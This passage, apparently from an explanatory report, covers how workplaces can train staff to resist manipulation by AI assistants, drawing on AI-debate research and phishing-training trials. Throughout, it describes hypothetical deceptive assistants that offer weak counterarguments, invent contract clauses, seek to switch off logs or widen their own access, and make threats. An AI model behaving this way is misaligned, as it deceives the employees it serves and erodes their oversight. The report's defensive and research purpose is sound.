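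People should look for only a few reasons. When Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to think of ways an event could have turned out differently, asking for two was more useful than asking for ten. People who struggled to find ten took the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome had been inevitable.

In all these experiments, people produced the opposing arguments themselves. An employee who asks the assistant for them relies on the system whose argument is in question. A manipulative assistant can offer two weak objections and answer both, and the employee can't tell whether the opposing case is weak or the assistant has made it look weak. The bookselling chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiment treated the unsponsored books in much the same way.

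A better exercise is for the release manager to close the chat and write down two ways in which skipping the second review could go wrong. She might think of the card payments that only her team handles. She can then raise these points with the assistant or, preferably, with a colleague. What she knows will limit her list, but the assistant won't have selected what goes on it.

### Two AI systems arguing before a human judge

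If one system can't be trusted to present both sides, an employer could have a second system argue the other side. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this approach in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human who knows less than either decides which is right. The proposal assumes that a convincing lie is harder to tell than to expose. If so, a deceptive system would lose to an opponent trained to win.

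The first experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Alicia Parrish, Harsh Trivedi and colleagues gave people hard questions about long passages, with a written argument for each of two answers. The arguments did not help people answer the questions.

Longer debates have worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael, Salsabila Mahdi and colleagues had skilled human debaters argue about short stories that the judge could not read in full. For comparison, a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question that expert. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single expert.

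A judge questioning a single expert is a fair model of an employee questioning an assistant. The judges could ask for as much evidence as they liked, but they still reached the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases. Adding an opponent who had read the same story and was trying to expose mistakes reduced those errors by more than a third.

Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. The judges were also more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which is encouraging because persuasive skill is usually a concern.

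In both successful experiments, debaters could quote from the story, and the software marked a quotation as genuine only if the words appeared there. The judges could therefore rely on some of the evidence without trusting either side. A debate between two AI assistants in an office would lack this protection unless the company linked their claims to records that neither assistant could alter.

The questions also had two possible answers, one of them correct, with a debater assigned to each, and few decisions at work are set up that way. Two copies of the same model might share a blind spot or a goal and agree when they should argue. The debaters in Khan and colleagues' study were also much weaker than current models, so the same accuracy might not hold against a far more capable deceiver.

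Walsh reports a related recommendation from the research on consultants, that companies should run separate "judge agents" whose only task is to criticise other systems' output. The study did not test these agents. They seem most likely to help if they come from a different developer, can open the original records, and report to someone who hasn't been in the conversation.

### Which requests to teach

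No experiment has compared these requests in an ordinary office, so the recommendations below combine results from different settings. Suppose the assistant reports that a supplier's new contract will save the company money.

| Request | What a deceptive assistant can do | How the employee can make it useful |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | Repeat the claim, or apologise and repeat it. | Leave it out. |
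| "Give me more evidence." | Add claims until nobody has time to check them. | Ask for the one record that would settle the question. |
| "Explain your reasoning." | Build a valid argument on a false figure. | Ask where each figure comes from, and look up the one that matters most. |
| "What is the case against?" | Offer weak objections and answer them. | Write two objections first, then ask a colleague for others. |
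| "Which clause sets the price, and on which page?" | Invent a clause or cite one that a later page overrides. | Open the signed contract and read the clause and any amendments. |

The last request has the best support. It is specific, so the assistant can't meet it with a flood of other facts. The answer is also easy to check, like the highlighted path through a maze, and the employee gets the contract from a place the assistant doesn't control. The request in the chat only tells her where to look. If she reads the clause in a copy pasted by the assistant, the likelihood ratio falls back towards 1.

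Before they ask, employees should decide what would count against the claim. The manager might write, "If the price can rise after the first year, I won't approve this." Without the note, she may treat whatever the assistant sends as an answer to her question. The note also makes it harder for the assistant to persuade her afterwards that the price rise is unimportant.

One round of questions is usually enough. If the reply contains no record the employee can check, she should treat the claim as unconfirmed and check it with another source, because challenging a persuasive system again gives it another chance to persuade her. Skills4Good AI suggests a useful warning sign, which is that the person has started assessing the assistant's reply to the objection instead of the original claim.

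If an assistant sends a long list of claims anyway, the employee can check the most important one and a few others at random. If 30% of the claims were false, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate for the most persuasive system, three random checks would find at least one false claim about 66% of the time. Finding a false claim would be a good reason to distrust the rest of the list. Finding three accurate ones would be a much weaker reason to trust it, since an assistant can mislead someone using only true claims.

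## How to run and test a workplace programme

Employees may know that they should check an assistant's claims and take large requests to a colleague, but not do so when they are busy. The best large-scale evidence on whether workplace training changes behaviour comes from training against phishing, in which attackers send fraudulent messages to get people to open a malicious link or give away a password. Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks a link.

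### Large trials of phishing training

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health. Over eight months, 19,789 employees in five groups received about one simulated phishing email a month. Anyone who clicked saw a lesson, of a different kind for each group, except in the fifth group, where they saw only an error page.

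The trained groups clicked on the test emails 1.7 percentage points less often, on average, than untrained staff. The choice of email mattered far more, since 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of staff had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails before clicking on the eighth.

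*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), an ETH Zurich study, found that training made employees more likely to fall for phishing. Over 15 months, 14,733 employees of a large company each received eight simulated phishing emails. Half saw a voluntary training page whenever they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half, and took a dangerous step such as entering a password 2,730 times, compared with 2,155. The page may have encouraged overconfidence, since 43% of those who remembered it said in a later questionnaire that it had made them feel safe. This explanation is tentative because only 151 people completed the questionnaire.

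Both trials tested lessons that people could close immediately. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested mandatory courses on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm and found no significant effect on clicking or reporting. However, only 462 people went untrained, because the firm was legally required to train nearly everyone. If about 10% of each group clicked, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 3 percentage points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego.

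### Why other studies find larger benefits

*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024), a meta-analysis of 69 studies, is more favourable. Training had an average effect of 0.75 standard deviations, which is fairly large. But the effect on knowledge, attitudes and similar measures was 1.02, while the effect on behaviour was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true average effect on behaviour could be zero or substantial. An employer that tests its course with a quiz will probably overestimate the course's effect on behaviour.

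The format of the course may matter less than vendors suggest. *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, a post on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog by one of the researchers, reports that games and presentations had somewhat larger effects than discussions, but the differences were not significant.

Low engagement helps to explain why field trials have been more disappointing than laboratory studies. Volunteers in one laboratory study spent 15 minutes on their training. At UC San Diego Health, more than half of the lessons lasted less than ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People were as likely to complete a later lesson as their first, so boredom with repeated lessons was probably not the cause. People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who saw one without finishing it. Those who completed several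 static lessons did worse with each additional one. But staff chose whether to finish, so these results may partly reflect differences between people who finish lessons and people who don't.

The benefits of training also fade. Ho and colleagues review studies in which security quiz scores returned to their original level four or five months after training, and one in which the gain was gone after a month. In their own trial, employees who had completed the organisation's annual security course in the past month clicked on phishing links about as often as those who were overdue for it.

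In a later study by Lain's group, lessons worked no better than emails warning people of the consequences of failing again. If much of the benefit comes from being reminded, an employer could get it more cheaply from a one-sentence reminder every few weeks than from an hour of training every year. The reminder should not threaten anyone, since people who fear punishment are less likely to report their own mistakes.

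### The value of staff reports

A better reason to involve staff, based on phishing research, is that they can warn one another. The company in the ETH study added a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate for 15 months, and those who were told their reports were correct reported more. In the last five of those months, staff reports would have exposed 252 large real phishing campaigns soon after the campaigns began.

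At the financial technology firm, Rozema and Davis compared the timing of reports and clicks for each combination of email and training group. In 36% to 55% of cases, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked on it. An early report gives the security team a chance to protect everyone else if someone reads it promptly.

In the ETH study, 68% of reports were accurate, but this figure includes reports of simulated emails. Of the 7,191 reports of other emails, 3,531 were about harmless messages and 2,371 about spam or unwanted newsletters, so only 18% were about anything worse. The company coped because an automatic filter examined the reports first and left its IT staff about 1.5 decisions a day.

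Feedback after a mistake can encourage reporting too. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated campaigns among 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one email tended to click on the next. This tendency largely disappeared when the feedback page included an appeal to report suspicious messages, or when it drew on emotions or mental shortcuts. It became slightly stronger when the page highlighted the warning signs in the email. The university did not assign the pages at random, but the result is a reason to end feedback with what to do next time instead of a detailed analysis of the message.

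### How a conversation differs from a bad link

A phishing email usually comes from a stranger, and an employee who is unsure can delete it and lose little. An AI assistant is a tool the employer has told staff to use, and its messages carry no warning sign such as a misspelt sender address. It can also answer objections, as GPT-4 did when consultants challenged it.

Walsh reports that the researchers who studied those consultants recommend asking the model for neutral, academic answers, in addition to outside checks and lessons on persuasive tactics. Asking for neutral answers costs nothing and may reduce habitual flattery, but a deceptive system can easily adopt a neutral tone.

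Reporting a manipulative AI assistant protects fewer people than reporting a phishing email, because a company can delete the email from every inbox, whereas the assistant may use a different argument with each employee. Reports should begin with what the assistant requested, since the request is more likely to stay the same. If three engineers separately report that the assistant wanted permission to switch off the same log, the company has a pattern to investigate, even if each conversation seemed reasonable.

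An AI assistant that has persuaded an engineer usually still needs the engineer to change a permission, approve a release or send a payment, so the company can put a check at that step. Phishing gives the employer less opportunity to intervene, because a stolen password can do damage within minutes.

### A programme for three groups of staff

No trial has tested a full programme against manipulation by AI systems, so the design below is an inference from the research on phishing and persuasion.

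| Staff | What they learn | What they practise |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who uses an AI assistant | Which decisions need a second person, what to keep out of the assistant's reach, and how to report | Checking one claim outside the chat and sending one report |
| People who grant access, approve releases or move money | How to separate a request from the argument for it, test the claims that matter, and refuse or delay | Conversations with a simulated manipulator and with an honest assistant |
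| Managers who receive reports | How to preserve records, cut off an assistant's access and look for repeated requests | A staged incident with one genuine report among several false alarms |

The general lesson should be short, because staff will skip a long one. People with no technical role should take it too. In the ETH study, employees who spent the day using one specialised program, such as shop staff, fell for more phishing emails than office workers did. A company should also train people who pass a test, since many of them will fail a later one.

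The second group needs more time because its members make the decisions that a manipulative system would try to influence. The company should build the rule about a second person into its software, so that a change to the assistant's access takes effect only after two people approve it. Employees then don't have to remember the rule, but the second approval is only useful if the colleague thinks independently. Suppose each person would approve a manipulative request 20% of the time. If they judge it independently, both will approve it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the colleague follows the first person's decision half the time and judges independently otherwise, the rate rises to 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 12%.

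Managers who receive reports need the authority to suspend an assistant's access while they investigate, and a deputy who can do the same at night. They should thank the person who reported, tell them what the investigation found, and treat an honest false alarm as a normal part of the job. They should respond the same way to people who report after giving in. In the ETH study, only 6% of untrained employees who took a dangerous step reported the email immediately afterwards. Some had presumably not realised their mistake, but a company can at least ensure that employees who notice a mistake have no reason to hide it, and give them the same leniency it offers for early disclosure of threats.

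Refreshers can be brief. A sentence on the approval form, such as "Has someone confirmed this outside the chat?", reminds people when they need it. In the ETH study, short warnings above simulated phishing emails reduced clicks by 64%, and more detailed warnings were not significantly better. Those warnings had an advantage, however, because they never appeared on legitimate emails. A sentence that appears on every approval form will probably have less effect, so an employer could change the wording occasionally and hold a 15-minute practice session every three months for people who approve important requests.

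### Practice with a simulated manipulator

An engineer could practise in a copy of the company's systems with no real data. She works on an ordinary task, such as finding out why a website is slow, with help from an AI assistant. In some sessions, the assistant has a hidden instruction to get permission to change the servers. In others, it has no hidden aim and may ask for something she should approve. She doesn't know which kind of session she is in.

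The trainer then assesses the employee's actions. She passes the manipulative session if she refuses the request or takes it to a colleague, even if she thought the assistant was honest. She passes the honest session if she approves the reasonable request after the normal checks. The honest sessions discourage her from learning to refuse every request.

After an employee fails a test, the next session should use the same tactic in a different setting. Hydari and colleagues found that people who had clicked on one simulated email were especially likely to click on the next if it used similar cues. Later sessions should change the tactic, so that staff do not learn to recognise only one script. Some should use accurate but one-sided arguments, without flattery or false urgency.

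The simulated manipulator should not be connected to real permissions, payments or mailboxes. Trainers should also read a sample of its conversations, because a model instructed to be manipulative may use tactics the trainers did not intend, including personal ones.

### False alarms and the cost of distrust

Suppose staff have 100,000 conversations with AI assistants, and one in 1,000 is manipulative. The staff report 60% of the manipulative conversations and 5% of the honest ones.

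| | Manipulative | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Reports | 60 | 4,995 | 5,055 |

Only 60 of the 5,055 reports (1.2%) are genuine. If each report takes 20 minutes to handle, staff spend about 28 hours for every genuine one. Managers who have just read eighty false alarms may also dismiss a real case.

Teaching staff to recognise more manipulation would barely increase the share of reports that are genuine. If staff reported 90% of manipulative conversations rather than 60%, that share would rise only to 1.8%. Reducing false alarms from 5% to 0.5% of honest conversations instead would raise the share to 10.7%.

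A company can get a larger improvement by asking staff to report suspicions only about conversations that include a request on its list of important decisions, such as widening the assistant's access. Suppose only 2,000 of the conversations include such a request, and 80 of the 100 manipulative conversations are among them. At the same reporting rates as before, the company would receive 48 genuine reports and 96 false alarms, so one report in three would be genuine. It would miss 12 cases that it would otherwise have heard about, but they concern less important decisions.

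Staff should report explicit threats and offers as an exception to this limit, whatever the assistant requests, because an honest assistant will rarely make one. Even good reporting misses 40% of manipulative conversations in this example, so the second approval should apply to every request on the list, including those nobody found suspicious.

Distrust causes problems beyond the time spent on reports. An employee who has learned to suspect the assistant may ignore it when it correctly warns that a backup has failed. If 1,000 employees each spend ten extra minutes daily rechecking harmless answers, the company loses about 167 working hours a day. A course should state which uses of the assistant need no special care.

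### How to test whether the course works

Companies often compare staff who have received a phishing lesson with staff who have not. This can mislead them, because only people who click receive the lesson. Among the university employees, those who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the others. A company might conclude from these rates that its lesson had doubled the risk. Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of another click by only 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, and that most repeat clicking reflected lasting differences between people.

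Random assignment avoids this problem. A company could assign staff to three groups, all of which follow the rule about second approvals. One group gets nothing more, another gets a short monthly reminder, and the third gets the course. The company would then learn whether the course adds anything to a reminder. It can train the other groups afterwards, as the financial technology firm did with its untrained group.

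Everyone then works through a mix of manipulative and honest conversations in the practice environment, in random order. The main outcomes are compliance, which is the share of people who grant the harmful request in a manipulative conversation, and the share who accept a sound request in an honest one. The company should also record how many people notice the manipulation, but a course can succeed without raising that number.

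The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the compliance rates without and with the course. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. To detect a fall from 20% to 10%, the company needs

7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.10² = 196,

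or about 200 people per group. The same number would detect a fall from 90% to 80% in the acceptance of honest requests, so one trial can look for both the benefit and the most likely side effect.

Detecting smaller effects requires far more people. A fall from 20% to 15% takes about 900 people per group. A fall of 1.7 points from 14%, similar to the result in San Diego, would take about 6,200 per group if each person were tested once. Ho and colleagues could detect it with fewer because they tested people repeatedly.

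A company may also need to assign whole teams rather than individuals to each group, since trained employees will talk to their colleagues. People in the same team tend to behave alike, so each adds less information. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates, the number of employees needed grows by a factor of 1 + (9 × 0.05) = 1.45, to about 284 per group. Smaller employers could run a joint trial, perhaps through the company that sells the course, as long as someone independent analyses the results.

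The first test should come within a week or so of the course and the second about six months later, before any refresher. If a quarter of staff are likely to miss the second test, the company should start with 267 people per group to have 200 left (200 / 0.75 = 267). A course that works only in the first week may still be useful, but staff would need to repeat it often.

Even a successful trial would not show that manipulation had become rare enough to ignore. As an example of strong evidence that a model cannot manipulate people, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99% confidence that it succeeds less than 0.1% of the time. Even if nobody gave in, a company would need about 4,600 tests to reach that standard, because 0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.01. Companies should therefore keep their limits on an assistant's access however well the course performs.

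### Consent and harm in drills

Staff at UC San Diego Health and at the company in the ETH study knew that their employer sometimes sent simulated phishing emails, but not when. Neither organisation debriefed everyone afterwards. UC San Diego Health assured employees that their results would not affect their jobs. The company in the ETH study cancelled one planned email, a fake message from the chief executive, because it caused internal confusion.

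Practice conversations can intrude more than a fake email, since people may tell an assistant about their health, their money or their opinion of their manager. Staff should know which weeks the exercises will run and what the company will record. They should be able to withdraw without giving a reason, because an employee may find it hard to refuse an employer. Withdrawing will be easier if line managers never see individual results.

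The experiments on manipulation by Akbulut and colleagues are a useful model. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work, and each session ended with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory comprehension quiz. An employer can use a similar debrief to correct any false claims made during the exercise, so that employees don't go back to work believing, for example, that the security team has dropped a rule.

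Simulated blackmail needs stricter limits. A company should never send employees an unannounced threat, even a vague one. Someone with a real secret may believe it is about to be exposed, and may suffer severe distress or do something harmful to prevent the exposure. Employees who later receive a genuine threat may also assume it is another exercise and wait for the debrief.

The safer alternative is an announced role-play about an invented employee with an invented secret. Participants practise the steps for a real threat, from saving the messages to finding the right person to tell. Anyone can sit out without explaining why, since the subject may be painful for people who have experienced blackmail or abuse. The exercise can show whether participants know where to report a threat and whether the manager who receives the report knows how to respond, but not how people would behave when frightened.

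### What employers must do and what AI developers publish

Until July 2026, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act required organisations that provide AI systems or use them in their work to try to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the article now requires them to take measures to support the development of that literacy instead. Employers no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026).

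The AI literacy duty is still binding. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) calls it an obligation of means, so an employer must make an effort but need not achieve a particular result. 9am's article for freelancers (2026) quotes European Commission guidance that national authorities would begin enforcing the duty on 2 August 2026 and could impose penalties.

The Act does not require a course on manipulation, but such a course fits its definition of AI literacy well, particularly for staff who control access or payments. The definition, reproduced in Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, covers the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and awareness of its risks and possible harm. In guidance written before the amendment, the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* warned that just asking staff to read a system's instructions might be ineffective and insufficient.

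Article 5 of the Act separately prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It does not cover how employers should prepare their staff. Much of the manipulation a workplace course would address, such as a one-sided argument for skipping a review, may also fall short of significant harm.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it would address persuasion through its rules on how models behave and how customers use them. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have referred to manipulation or related ideas in public documents about their models,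 and that Google has published test results for Gemini 3 Pro.

These documents mainly cover what a model can or should do, and a developer would not normally use them to describe how it prepares its own employees. A customer who wants to know should ask the developer, and should also ask whether it has tested for manipulation in conversations with real people, and on what subjects.

An employer may be able to add the subject to a course it already runs. UC San Diego Health's annual security training, for example, focuses on social engineering, the manipulation of people to get past security. Adding material on AI assistants to such a course would be cheap and would help the employer document its efforts under Article 4. But recently completing the UC San Diego course made no detectable difference to whether staff clicked on phishing emails. An employer that relies on a similar course may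 therefore meet its legal duty without making its staff any harder to manipulate.
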